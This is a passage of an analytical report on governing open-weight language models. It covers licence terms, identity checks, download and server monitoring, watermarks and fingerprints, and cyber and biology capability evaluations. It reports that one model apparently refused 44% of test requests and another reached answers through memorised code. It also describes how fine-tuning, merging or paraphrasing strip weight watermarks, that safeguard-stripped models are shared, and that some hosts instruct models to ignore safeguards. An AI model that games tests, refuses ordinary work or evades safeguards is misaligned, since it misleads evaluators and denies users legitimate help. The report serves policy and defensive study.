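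The threshold counts a company's entire revenue, not just what it earns from Kimi. Huxiu's *开源模型们不想让所有人都免费使用了* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site, explains the consequences. A start-up with annual revenue of $19 million, all from selling access to models, needs no agreement, while a cloud company with revenue of $10 billion needs one as soon as it offers K3 to customers.

How many hosts this covers depends on the market. The newsletter Interconnected calls the threshold "comically low" and says almost every cloud platform that resells models exceeds it. Huxiu reports that SiliconFlow, China's largest independent company of this kind, took in only about $7.7 million in 2025, so within China the rule mainly affects very large companies such as Alibaba Cloud.

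Moonshot's main aim seems to be money, since it has reportedly asked some hosts for up to 30% of their revenue from the model. An agreement could also require the host to check its customers or report abuse, although this clause doesn't. Moonshot would know the host's name but not the names of the host's users. The clause doesn't cover a criminal who rents a few machines for private use, and a licence would hardly deter one anyway. Some developers require even less. DeepSeek, for example, releases V4-Pro under the standard MIT licence, which lets any company host the model without contacting DeepSeek.

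### Does a model's size bring identification back?

Anyone who rents machines to run a very large model leaves a customer record with a cloud company. How many users this covers depends mainly on how much memory the model needs. For the weights alone, the sum is simple:

memory in bytes = number of parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

Developers often compress models to 4 bits, or half a byte, per parameter. A model with 20 billion parameters then needs about 10 gigabytes, and one with 2.8 trillion, such as Kimi K3, needs about 1.4 terabytes. Willison (2026) gives Kimi K3's download size as 1.56 terabytes. According to NVIDIA, the model uses only 104 billion of its parameters at a time. That saves computation but not much memory, because the selection changes from one token to the next and the computer has to keep the rest available.

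A typical server for this work has eight chips with 141 gigabytes of memory each, or about 1.1 terabytes in total, so K3 would need two servers. Renting both would cost $48 an hour at an assumed $3 per chip-hour. Outlook Business reports that analysts expect few users to run K3 on their own infrastructure because of the cost.

A cloud company usually has an email address, a means of payment and a log of which machines the customer rented and when. If police trace an attack to one of those machines, they can ask the company who was paying for it. These records are more useful for investigating attacks than preventing them, because a cloud company doesn't ordinarily monitor what customers do on the machines they rent and may not even know that a customer is running a language model. An inference provider is better placed to detect misuse because it has both the account and the prompts.

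Customer records don't seem to deter criminals either. One of the ShinyHunters affiliates in Anthropic's report searched 1.8 million Android apps for passwords and keys on ten machines rented from Amazon. The company behind a network of fake dating profiles ran its system on Google Cloud. Neither ran an open-weight model on the rented machines, but both misused AI while they were customers of a large cloud company. Customers may also give false or stolen names.

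For the largest models, identification fails for a different reason. Tse and colleagues argue that misuse of these models is mostly a concern with well-resourced groups, because running and altering them takes so much computing and expertise. Those groups are also the most likely to own the hardware, and a group that does, such as an intelligence service with its own data centre, doesn't need an account with a provider.

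A smaller model, with 20 billion parameters, fits on a laptop with 16 gigabytes of memory. If a user got the files from a friend on a memory stick, even the hosting platform has no record of that user.

That leaves people who want a very large model but don't have the hardware to run it. This group probably includes many small criminal gangs, but it will shrink as smaller models improve. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 matches Kimi K3 on a general index of ability with about a quarter as many parameters. At 4 bits, its 753 billion parameters take up roughly 377 gigabytes, and Apple was already selling a desktop computer with 512 gigabytes of memory in 2025. That computer was expensive and would run such a model far more slowly than a rented server, but nobody else would have a record of what its owner asked.

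### The case against identity checks

Identity checks exclude some honest people. Hundreds of millions of people have no official identity document, and others have one that a foreign company's software won't accept. Anthropic's security scheme requires a paid account and an original document, not a photocopy. To get Red Team Access, a small testing firm without a recognised industry credential must have been registered for at least a year and employ at least two certified testers. Independent researchers can't apply for it. These conditions are reasonable for a tool that helps people break into computers, but they would be very harsh for a general chatbot.

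OpenAI replies that checks widen access, because without them a company would choose the users it favours. It wants "clear, objective criteria" that people it doesn't know can meet. This is a fair point about the most dangerous capabilities, since far more people can apply to Anthropic's October scheme than could join the list of organisations it chose in April. The argument is weaker for ordinary uses, where the alternative to a check is usually open access.

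Identity checks may also lead people to censor themselves, and the questions they decide not to ask are hard to count. A woman who wants a summary of her father's cardiology letter might not ask for one if she has to upload her passport first. Someone who asks about an abortion or how to organise a protest has more to fear. The VPNs that hid the influence operators from OpenAI also protect people under governments that punish dissent, and a provider that insisted on documents would expose both groups.

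Identity checks can spread beyond the purpose that justified them. Techzine (2026) reported that, under a privacy policy in force from 8 July, Anthropic may ask users of its free and paid consumer plans for government identification and biometric data, such as a face scan. The policy refers only to "certain circumstances", so users can't tell in advance what would trigger a request.

Finally, whoever handles the identity documents becomes a target for thieves. Anthropic's threat report describes a spy group, which it links to Russia, that stole more than 300,000 national identity records from a government authority in North Africa. Losing an AI provider's records could do more harm, because they might tie a verified name to months of private conversations. The provider can reduce the danger by having a specialist firm check the document, pass on only the result and delete the image, but users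 must then trust that firm as well.

Identity checks give less protection for open-weight models, because someone with bad intentions can avoid an inference provider's passport check by running the same weights elsewhere. Strict checks are therefore easiest to justify for abilities that no downloadable model yet has.

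## What can be monitored after weights are released

Once people run a model on their own machines, its developer can no longer read their prompts or look up their accounts, but some evidence is still available. Hosting platforms count downloads, some privately run servers accept requests from anyone on the internet, people publish modified versions, and the model's text may contain a hidden watermark. How useful this evidence is depends on who can collect it and whether the users of greatest concern leave any.

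### Downloads and traffic

A hosting platform such as Hugging Face counts requests for a model's files and publishes the totals. These can overstate or understate the number of users. If a software company's automated test downloads a model to a fresh machine every time a programmer changes the code, a thousand changes add 1,000 to the count, all from one company. If a university downloads the same model once and copies it to 300 machines for its students, the count rises by 1. The count also can't show whether anyone ran the model afterwards, or what for.

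No fixed correction can remove the effect of automated downloads from download counts, because automated systems fetch some models more often than others. Comparing one model's downloads from month to month is more reliable than comparing two models, although a single large customer can still cause a jump.

The download count on the original model's page also leaves out altered versions, which have their own pages. In *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs*, Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues (2025) report almost 200,000 edited models on Hugging Face, with over 200 million downloads in total.

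Inference providers have better figures because they process the requests. Routers, which pass a customer's request on to one of several providers, also have better figures, and some publish rankings of models by the number of tokens handled. Token counts are closer to actual use than download counts are, but they are a poor guide to the number of users. A coding agent that reads a 100,000-token project fifty times uses 5 million tokens, as many as 5,000 short chats of 1,000 tokens each. A router's ranking also covers only its own customers, so it excludes people who run the model themselves.

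A provider could tell the model's developer much more, such as what customers use the model for, but there are legal obstacles. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller et al., 2026) cites research that found activity logs may contain personal data, which a company can't lawfully share without consent. The research also found that promises to business customers may rule out sharing. Providers can publish summaries instead, but removing more detail to protect users makes the summaries less informative.

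### Scanning the internet for model servers

Researchers can also look for computers running the models. Ollama is a free program that runs open-weight models on a person's own computer. By default, it accepts requests only from that computer, but if the owner changes one setting, it accepts them from anyone on the internet who finds it.

The security research group SentinelLABS and Censys, a company that scans the internet, spent 293 days searching for machines running Ollama. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers*, which The Hacker News (2026) covered in January, reports 7.23 million observations of 175,108 hosts in 130 countries. A little over 30% of the hosts were in China.

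The roughly 23,000 hosts that the scanners saw more than 100 times each are a better guide to the number of lasting servers than the total host count. They make up about 13% of the hosts but produced nearly 76% of the observations. The 36% of hosts seen exactly once account for less than 1% of observations. Home internet connections often change address, so the scanners may also have counted some machines more than once.

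A server that answers can reveal a good deal about itself, including which models it holds and what they can do:

- Meta's Llama family was the most common, followed by Alibaba's Qwen2 and Google's Gemma 2, whichever way the researchers counted.
- Of the compression formats they saw, 72% used 4 bits per weight, and the most common size was 8 to 14 billion parameters. This is what one would expect from people with ordinary hardware.
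- Over 48% of the hosts advertised tool calling, which means that the model can trigger other software as well as write text.
- At least 201 hosts gave their models a standard set of instructions to ignore safeguards.

The last figure is only about 0.1% of the hosts, but it doesn't measure the share of bad actors. The researchers could find these instructions only where the server disclosed them, and someone who runs weights with the refusals already removed doesn't need them.

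The survey provided less information about who owned the machines. An internet address usually identifies the company that runs the network, such as a cloud company or a home broadband provider, which may know who its customer is. The researchers could not classify the networks of 16% to 19% of the hosts, depending on the method. SentinelLABS notes that a cloud company can switch off a server it rents out, but security teams usually have no legal authority over a machine in someone's home.

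Even a correct address may lead to the wrong person. Many of these servers don't require a password, so a criminal can use someone else's server to write spam. Investigators who trace the spam to the server will find its owner first.

The biggest gap in the survey comes from Ollama's default settings, under which a computer accepts requests only from itself and so doesn't show up in a scan. Scans also miss company servers behind firewalls and machines that run other programs. The share of all Ollama users that the survey found is therefore unknown. It overrepresents people who left a server open by accident or didn't mind doing so, and it misses careful users, whether they are hospitals or criminals.

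Attackers also scan for open AI servers. The security company GreyNoise set up decoy AI servers and recorded 91,403 attack sessions between October 2025 and January 2026, according to ThaiCERT's *Over 91,000 AI Attack Attempts Detected, Targeting Ollama and OpenAI-Related Systems* (2026). Analysts thought most of the attackers were looking for weaknesses to exploit later. Researchers can use decoys to learn what strangers send to an open server, but decoys mainly catch people who attack AI systems. They provide much less information about people who use a model to attack someone else.

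### Family trees and vanishing restrictions

Many people who alter a model publish the result, and a hosting platform can ask them to name the model they started from. Researchers can use these declarations to draw a family tree, with the original at the top and its fine-tuned, compressed and merged versions below. Anyone can view the tree, but it leaves out private copies and public models whose makers didn't name the parent honestly.

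Merging combines the weights of two or more models without further training, often to join their skills. This complicates monitoring because a merged model has several parents. People have shared over 40,000 merged models on Hugging Face, according to *Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging* (Scharff, Gloaguen and colleagues, 2026).

A model's family tree helps in checking whether its developer's conditions carry over to models derived from it. Some developers forbid certain uses, such as fraud, in the licence or in a separate policy. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) looked at the licences of the top 500 open-weight models and found that 61.4% had permissive licences of the kind common in open-source software. Another 17.8% had custom licences that restrict use, and Google's Gemma models, 3.4%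 of the total, came with a separate use policy.

Alibaba's Qwen models make up 19.2% of the 500, and most of them carry the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. Qwen also has a usage policy, but the model cards, the pages that describe each model, don't mention it, so users can miss its restrictions.

Apache 2.0 does not require someone who fine-tunes one of these models and uploads the result to pass on the separate usage policy. *Current Model Cards* argues that the licence leaves no legal room for later limits on use. The next person sees an Apache licence and has no reason to look for anything else, so after a few rounds of this the policy has disappeared without anyone breaking a rule. With a custom licence, an uploader who leaves out the restrictions may well be in breach, but the licence can be enforced only if someone notices.

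A hosting platform could find differences by comparing each model's stated terms with those of the model it was built from. This would take little effort and would help businesses that want to comply. However, fraudsters are unlikely to have read the terms, and the comparison wouldn't show whether anyone had used the model for fraud.

### How a watermark works

Counting and scanning start from the model or the machine. A watermark starts from a piece of text that somebody has found, such as a fake news article, and tests whether a particular model wrote it. The design that most later work builds on comes from Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*. It adds three steps each time the model is about to produce a token:

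1. The program uses the previous token to set up a random number generator.
2. The generator splits the model's whole vocabulary into a "green" list and a "red" list.
3. The program slightly raises the scores of the green tokens, then picks the next token as usual.

The lists change at every step, so the text doesn't keep repeating the same favoured words. When several words would do equally well, the small boost makes the model pick a green one more often than chance would predict. The boost rarely changes the result if the next token is almost certain, as with "Obama" after "Barack".

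To test a text, a program that knows the rule recreates the lists and counts the green tokens. It doesn't need the model. It then calculates a score:

z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

Here T is the number of tokens in the text, G is the number of green tokens, and γ (gamma) is the share of the vocabulary on the green list. Someone who writes without knowing the lists should use about γT green tokens. The numerator is therefore the surplus of green tokens over that number, and the denominator is how much the count typically varies by chance.

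In a 200-token text with half the vocabulary on the green list, chance alone would give about 100 green tokens, with a standard deviation of √50, or about 7.1. A text with 130 green tokens therefore scores 30 ÷ 7.1, or about 4.2. Kirchenbauer and colleagues count any score above 4 as a detection, and only about 3 in 100,000 unmarked texts should score that high. In their experiment with 200-token texts, the marked texts averaged 159.5 green tokens, a score of about 8.4, and the test detected 98.4% of them.

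Watermarks are harder to detect in short texts. A 50-token message with the same 65% share of green tokens as the example above scores only about 2.1, far too low to count as a detection. Predictable texts, such as standard computer code or a passage the model has memorised, also carry little signal because the model had few plausible tokens to choose from.

A social network that tested a million human posts would also wrongly flag about 30, even if the test worked exactly as designed. Text that repeats a phrase many times can cause more false alarms, because the same pair of tokens gets the same colour every time. Kirchenbauer and colleagues suggest counting each repeated phrase once.

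A developer can publish the watermarking rule, so that anyone can test texts for the watermark, or keep it secret, which makes the watermark harder to remove. Secrecy also makes it hard for outsiders to check that there is a watermark. Anthropic announced that Claude models released after 2 August 2026 carry a version of Google's SynthID-Text watermark. Desyatirikov (2026), in *Watermark Claims Under Test*, tried to confirm this without the secret key, but a published test detected no watermark in any of ten set-ups.

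A redesigned test found a suspicious pattern in Claude Fable's word choices that did not appear in two Claude models listed as unmarked at the time. But Fable refused 44% of the requests, and refused some versions of the prompt more than others, which made the result inconclusive under the rules Desyatirikov had fixed in advance. In a later check, an unmarked open-weight model also produced a shift of similar size. For now, people without the key or access to Anthropic's detector have to rely on the company's statements about which models are marked.

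### Watermarks that travel with the weights

A company can use this kind of watermark on a hosted model because it controls the program that picks each token, but with an open-weight model the user controls that program. The weights produce a score for each possible token, and separate code raises the scores of the green ones. Anyone who downloads the weights can run them with ordinary code that leaves out this step, and the text will have about the same share of green tokens as human writing. A user who has never heard of watermarks may do this just by choosing different software.

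Researchers have therefore tried to put the signal into the weights themselves. One method, distillation, trains a model to imitate a watermarked model's output until it favours green tokens on its own. Another, GaussMark, adds a little secret random noise to some of the weights. The noise slightly changes the model's word choices, and someone who has the secret can test a text for the effect. This test needs the original model and more computing than counting green tokens, so checking for many developers' watermarks would be expensive for a platform.

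The harder problem is that people alter models after downloading them. Gloaguen and colleagues tested how well these watermarks survive such changes, using Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters. They watermarked the model, altered it, had it write 100 texts of 200 tokens each, and counted how many the detector still recognised. They set the detector to wrongly flag 5% of unmarked texts, so a detection rate near 5% is no better than chance.

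| What happened to the model | Texts detected, distilled green-list watermark | Texts detected, GaussMark |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 99% | 99% |
| Compression to 4 bits (one common method) | 98% | 97% |
| Even merge with the unmarked original | 50% | 68% |
| Merge weighted 70% towards the unmarked original | 17% | 33% |
| Full fine-tuning on maths, 2,500 steps | 55% | 66% |
| Full fine-tuning on general web text, 500 steps | 35% | 48% |
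| Full fine-tuning on general web text, 2,500 steps | 22% | 29% |

Each test used only 100 texts, so differences of a few points mean little, but the overall pattern is clear. Compression does almost no damage to the watermarks, because it is meant to preserve the model's behavior. This helps monitoring, because most of the models in the Ollama survey were compressed. Fine-tuning all the weights on general text, however, ruins both watermarks within 500 steps.

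The maths results in the table overstate how well the watermark survives fine-tuning, because Gloaguen and colleagues fine-tuned on maths but tested on news articles. When they tested on maths, detection dropped significantly. A watermark fades fastest in the subject people fine-tune the model for, which is usually the subject they then use it for.

Training the watermark on more text can help it survive fine-tuning to some extent. Gloaguen and colleagues increased the amount from about 40 million tokens to about 9 billion, using GPT-2, a much smaller model. After 2,500 steps of fine-tuning on web text, the detection rate at a stricter setting was 63%, compared with 47% for the standard method. They point out that this much training would be expensive for a large model.

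Scharff and colleagues later developed the first watermark designed to survive merging. At every training step, they temporarily blended the marked model with its unmarked original and trained the blend to keep the watermark. With one common merging method, this raised detection by 25 percentage points on average compared with ordinary distillation. Fine-tuning still cut detection from about 98% to between 15% and 25% on the subject of the fine-tuning, and to between 28% and 40% on other subjects.

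*MarkTune* (Zhao, Wu and Block, 2025) strengthens GaussMark by rewarding the model during training for text that carries a clear signal, while training it to keep its writing good. On news text from a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, this raised detection from 79% to 96%, with the detector set to flag 1% of unmarked texts. Zhao and colleagues report that the signal was still substantial after 1,500 steps of fine-tuning with LoRA, which saves compute by leaving the original weights unchanged and training a small set of additional ones. Gloaguen and colleagues had found that LoRA weakens watermarks much less than full fine-tuning does, so the result doesn't show that MarkTune's signal would survive full fine-tuning.

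People can also change the text instead of the model. MarkTune's detector still caught 86% of texts after software translated them into French and back, and a similar share after light paraphrasing. Heavier paraphrasing reduced detection to 25%.

All these experiments used models of 8 billion parameters or fewer, and the figures may not carry over to a model with trillions. The results do suggest that a watermark in the weights would identify text from people who use a model as released or only compress it. That probably covers many users, such as students who hand in unedited essays. A disinformation group could remove the signal with some fine-tuning, use a model that never had one, or run its articles through a paraphrasing tool.

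### Fingerprints and ancestry

A cloud company may sell access to a renamed copy of Kimi K3 as a "new" model. Moonshot would want to know, because its licence requires large hosts to sign an agreement. It could try to recognise the copy by a fingerprint, which is a property that identifies a model or its derivatives.

A developer can plant a fingerprint before release by training the model to give an odd answer to a secret prompt. If the developer later suspects that a service is running the model, it can send the service that prompt and check for the answer. This doesn't require access to the service's weights. But further training may erase the response, and a host that discovers the prompt can block it.

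The other approach compares the weights. Training starts from random numbers, so models trained separately from scratch end up with unrelated weights even if they behave alike, while a fine-tuned copy keeps most of its parent's weights. Casper and colleagues describe statistical tests of whether two models were trained independently, and methods that reconstruct a family tree from weights alone. These methods can correct a tree when an uploader has lied about a model's parent or left it out. They need both sets of weights, so they work on public uploads but not on services that don't release their weights.

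Either approach can produce false matches. An unrelated model might give the odd answer by coincidence, so the answer should be very unlikely. Comparing more models also produces more false matches. If a test wrongly matches 1% of unrelated pairs, comparing one model with 40,000 unrelated models will produce about 400 false matches. The threshold for a match therefore has to be far stricter in such a search than in a test of one suspected copy.

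Imitation is harder to rule out. Zhao and colleagues trained an unmarked model to copy the outputs of a watermarked one, and it picked up most of the watermark. A test based on behaviour could therefore flag a model that imitates the developer's model but contains none of its weights. Imitation might also break the developer's terms, but it is a different accusation from copying the weights, and a developer should know which one it is making. Comparing the two models' weights would show whether they had been copied, if the developer could get the suspect model's weights.

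A more reliable record would come from developers. Casper and colleagues also describe proofs of training, which use cryptography to show that a model was trained in a particular way. These could help an honest company show where its model came from, but someone who wants to hide a model's origin won't supply one.

### A model is not a suspect

Suppose the police use a detector and conclude that a certain open-weight model wrote a long phishing email. Thousands of people may have that model's files, and none of them had to register. To find the sender, the police still need evidence such as the email account, the payment trail or the server that sent the message. Identifying the model may help them link several emails to one campaign, but it is only weak evidence of a link if the model is popular.

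A developer could narrow down whose copy produced a text by giving every approved applicant a slightly different copy of the model, each with its own secret watermark. Zhao and colleagues found that text marked with one key set off the detector for another about as rarely as unmarked text did. But if each applicant's detector wrongly flags 1% of texts, an unmarked text would match about ten out of 1,000 applicants. The developer would need a much stricter threshold, and longer texts to reach it.

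If each recipient's copy of a model carries its own watermark, a correct match would identify only the person who received that copy. Such watermarks might have helped Meta find the source of the 2023 LLaMA leak, which would have been of some use, but they would not have identified the people who used the leaked copies.

This limit benefits honest users. If a watermark identified the person who used the model, a government could trace an anonymous pamphlet to its writer as easily as the police could trace a phishing email.

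### Indirect signals

Tse and colleagues suggest that developers can also learn from public derivatives, abuse of comparable hosted models, and warnings that organisations share with each other. They acknowledge that these sources don't restore the visibility lost when weights are released.

Abuse on hosted models is probably the most informative of the three. If Anthropic or OpenAI catches criminals using its models to write fake dating profiles, other criminals are very likely trying the same with open weights. Abuse found by inference providers that host the open-weight model itself is even more closely comparable. These cases help a developer decide what to test before its next release, but they are a poor guide to how common each kind of abuse is, because people who expect a provider to ban them have the most reason to run a model privately.

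Removals by hosting platforms are harder to interpret, because a rise could mean that users are uploading more harmful models or that the platform is looking harder. Casper and colleagues note that platforms struggle to identify models that break their rules, partly because there are so many. Consistent with this, *Consiglieres in the Shadow* reports that Hugging Face had flagged only a small share of stripped models. Removals therefore reflect the platform's effort more than the supply of harmful models.

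Incident reports come closest to measuring harm because they start from something that went wrong. But someone has to notice the problem, realise that AI was involved and report it. A victim of a phishing email can rarely tell whether a model wrote it, let alone which one. Participants in workshops held by NIST, the US standards agency, complained that incident monitoring depends heavily on news coverage. Rao and colleagues, who wrote up the workshops, add that each incident database uses its own criteria, so combining their totals is risky.

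Their report, known as NIST AI 800-4, is the fullest official account of what makes monitoring difficult. It draws on three workshops in 2025, with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies, and on 87 papers. Its subject is AI systems in use, and it explicitly leaves out how models spread. Most of the problems it describes therefore affect organisations that can already see their own systems:

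- There are no agreed standards for what to measure, or for which tools to trust.
- Developers don't learn how customers use their models unless the companies in between collect that information and pass it on.
- Employees use AI through personal accounts that their employer can't see.
- Monitoring can itself invade privacy. Even without a name, the times and details of someone's activity in an incident report may be enough to identify them.

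NIST (2026) released the report on 9 March with a list of questions it considers unsettled, including how often to monitor and how to combine automated and human checks.

Open weights make most of these problems worse, because there may be no intermediary company to ask for information. Reporting is the problem most open to improvement. A hospital that runs a model on its own premises could report a dangerous failure without sharing any patient's prompt, and a bank could report a wave of convincing scam emails. Rao and colleagues cite research that found no central body to receive such reports, and workshop participants were unsure where to send them.

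## How much misuse public weights add

Outsiders can observe so little of what people do with downloaded weights that nobody can simply count the harm. The case for holding weights back therefore rests on an argument with five premises:

1. The model can materially help someone do serious harm.
2. People who want to do such harm will obtain the model and use it.
3. They could not do as well with what already exists.
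4. Defenders gain less from the model than attackers do.
5. Holding the weights back would prevent the harm or usefully delay it.

Each kind of harm needs a separate assessment, because a model that adds a lot to hacking may add very little to fraud. If each of the argument's five premises is 80% likely, given the ones before it, the chance that all five are true is about 33% (0.8⁵). That could still be reason enough to withhold the weights if the harm were as grave as an epidemic.

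### Premise 1: what open models can do in a cyberattack

Most of the evidence on the first premise is about computer attacks, because testers can simulate them safely and score them automatically. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) reports two kinds of test on GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro.

The first was a set of 70 short tasks at four levels of difficulty. The easiest 18 require a technical background but little knowledge of security, and the hardest 8 require ten or more years of experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. At all four levels, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months earlier. V4-Pro matched a model released five months before it.

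The second was a simulated company network called "The Last Ones", with about 20 machines. An attack on it takes 32 steps, or roughly 20 hours of work for a human expert. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released just under seven months earlier. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not a leading model for cyber.

AISI concluded that open models were 4 to 7 months behind, compared with 6 to 10 months for those released between January and September 2025. The open models were also cheaper. At the developers' list prices, a full-length run on the network cost about $85 with either Claude model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. A low price partly makes up for lower ability, because an attacker can afford more attempts.

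The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested GLM-5.2 separately and also found its cyber ability similar to that of Opus 4.6. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) includes results from ExploitBench, a public test built on 41 real flaws in the software Chrome uses to run web code. A model scores points for each stage it reaches in turning a known flaw into a working attack. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4%, while GPT-5.5 scored 40.7% and Claude Mythos Preview 57.2%.

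Later that month the two institutes tested Kimi K3 together, shortly before Moonshot published its weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model scored 32% on ExploitBench, against 24% for GLM-5.2 in this round. The leading American models averaged 76.2%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Kimi K3 did not reach the most serious stage, which gives an attacker control of the target, on any of the 41 flaws, while the leading models reached it on an average of 20.

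On the simulated network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. But one of Kimi K3's ten runs completed the whole attack, and an attacker cares more about that run than about the average. If the true success rate is one in ten and the attempts are independent, 20 attempts give an 88% chance of at least one success. However, ten runs are too few to establish the rate, and failed attempts on a real network might alert someone, whereas the simulation has no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

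The Decoder offers a possible reason why Kimi K3 did worse here than on general tests. An American official had accused Moonshot of training the model on Claude's answers. Anthropic's filters block advanced requests about attacks, so data collected from Claude would contain few answers to such requests. This is speculation, but if it's right, the safeguards on closed models also slow the progress of open models that imitate them.

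Two later comparisons used newer models. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Lee and Barry, 2026) used an index that the research group Epoch AI builds from several cyber tests. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that GLM-5.3 scored 160 on the index, between GPT-5.4 at 157 and GPT-5.5 at 162, while the best closed models by then scored 171. They warn that some scores rest on only a few tests. In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported results from three new simulated networks with stronger security.

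| Comparison | Open-weight model | Closed model with similar results | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, short tasks | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Claude Opus 4.6 (February) | 4 months |
| AISI, simulated network | GLM-5.2 (June) | Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Just under 7 months |
| CAISI, combined cyber score | GLM-5.2 (June) | Claude Opus 4.6 (February) | 4 months |
| Lee and Barry, cyber index | GLM-5.3 (August) | GPT-5.4 (March) to GPT-5.5 (April) | 6 to 7 months |
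| AISI, three new networks | Kimi K3.1 Pro (October, weights in November) | Claude Mythos 5 (June) | About 4 months, or 5 to the weights |

The figures are closer than they seem, because AISI counts from one model's release to the other's, while Lee and Barry count back from October. Measured from GLM-5.3's release in August, Lee and Barry's gap would be four to five months.

The size of the gap is uncertain for other reasons too. AISI made no special effort to get the best out of the open models, so it may have slightly underestimated them. Familiar test material can instead lead to overestimates. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes tests by the security company Irregular in which the model looked for flaws planted in open-source code. Code it had memorised in training contributed to about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular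 examined. Closed models also draw on memorised code, so their scores are inflated too. On general ability, *how far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, found that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two compared with private ones, although poor hosting of the open models may explain some of the difference.

This doesn't change the conclusion about the first premise much. In the same round of tests, Irregular found that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 simulated attacks at least once. Open models can carry out substantial parts of an attack on a weakly protected network, and they are becoming more capable even though their gap with closed models has stayed about the same.

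### Premise 1: high scores in biology, but weaker evidence of harm

Tests can measure what a model knows about biology, but it is much harder to show that this knowledge would help someone make a weapon. Zhang (2026) notes in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* that in August 2025 gpt-oss-120b scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's leading closed model on practical laboratory knowledge. The best models were within five points of the estimated score for human experts.

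The safety organisation SaferAI found that GLM-5.2, a newer open model, was only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on biology and cyber tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. The model refused none of the biology tasks, which covered knowledge with both peaceful and harmful uses. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often, and in more detail, than the American models it tested. But CAISI did not check whether the answers were right, so a detailed wrong answer counted as much as a correct one.

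The most worrying evidence comes from a closed model, Claude Opus 4.6. In February 2026 Anthropic acknowledged that, even after extensive tests, it could not confidently rule out that the model might help "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction. Open models have since passed Opus 4.6 in general ability. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, put Kimi K3.1 Pro only 93 days behind the closed frontier on 3 December. A model can have strong general ability but know less about biology, particularly if its developer filtered the training data. But Anthropic's doubt about Opus 4.6 very likely applies to some downloadable models too, and those have no filter outside the model.

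A better test might not settle the matter. Zhang quotes the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told Canadian legislators that current tests can show a system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe".

### Premise 2: who would obtain the model, and who would help them

Anyone can download an open-weight model, but people differ in what they can do with it. Tse and colleagues divide users into four tiers:

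- Ordinary users run a model as they find it and rely on tools and tricks that other people have published.
- Skilled developers can fine-tune or edit a model on a single machine with public software.
- Professional teams can retrain the whole model and build software around it that carries out long tasks.
- Well-resourced actors have expertise, private data, money and computing power comparable to a developer's own.

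Tse and colleagues explain that assessing each tier separately underestimates the risk from ordinary users. These users can't remove a model's safeguards themselves, but one professional team can do it and publish the result for everybody else to download. The thousands of models on Hugging Face with their safeguards removed suggest that this already happens routinely.

The largest models need servers, so hardware delays hobbyists more than well-funded groups. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a finding from August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics chip matched the leading models from at most a year earlier. If that still holds, within a year hobbyists will be able to run models as capable as those only well-funded groups can run today.

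A stripped model still doesn't give an ordinary user everything a skilled team has. Zhang proposes describing potential attackers by six attributes:

- technical sophistication;
- prior knowledge of the field;
- organisational capacity;
- infrastructure;
- money;
- the time they can spend.

A model mainly adds knowledge and technical skill. Someone who wants to spread a disease would also need a laboratory, materials and probably months without being discovered. A fraudster also needs a way to receive the money. A hacker who works alone, however, often lacks technical skill, so a capable model may help the hacker far more than it helps the person trying to spread a disease. An assessment that refers only to "malicious actors" hides this difference.

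Some people want to cause mass harm, but there is no good estimate of how many would use a language model to do it. Casper, Kamachee and colleagues (2026), in *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, write that developers and government testers now treat a major terrorist attack with AI help as a credible concern. They make nine falsifiable predictions about the first such attack. These are more useful than a general warning, but they are not evidence that anyone has tried to carry one out.

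### Premise 2: recorded misuse and laboratory demonstrations

The clearest harm from open weights so far comes from models that make images. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) describe several incidents in which people used such models to create sexual images of others without consent. By 2020, one bot on the messaging app Telegram had already produced over 100,000 sexualised images of women with older techniques. But people can fine-tune an open image model to depict a particular person, and someone with no technical skill can then use the result, sometimes on a phone. Kapoor and colleagues also warn that computer-generated images of child abuse could overwhelm the police.

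There is less evidence of misuse for language models. One of the few reports of regular use comes from OpenAI, which found that China's covert online operations emphasise Chinese open-weight models. In July 2025 Ukraine's computer emergency team, CERT-UA, described malware that sent requests to an open-weight Qwen model and ran the commands it got back. CERT-UA linked the malware, with moderate confidence, to a Russian state hacking group. The attackers used Hugging Face's hosted service instead of installing the model themselves, so a company could in principle have noticed the requests and blocked them.

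A second, similar-looking case was a research prototype. In August 2025 the security company ESET announced that it had found ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until they pay, that used OpenAI's smaller gpt-oss model. Researchers at New York University then explained that they had built it. It showed that such software was possible, but nobody had used it against a victim.

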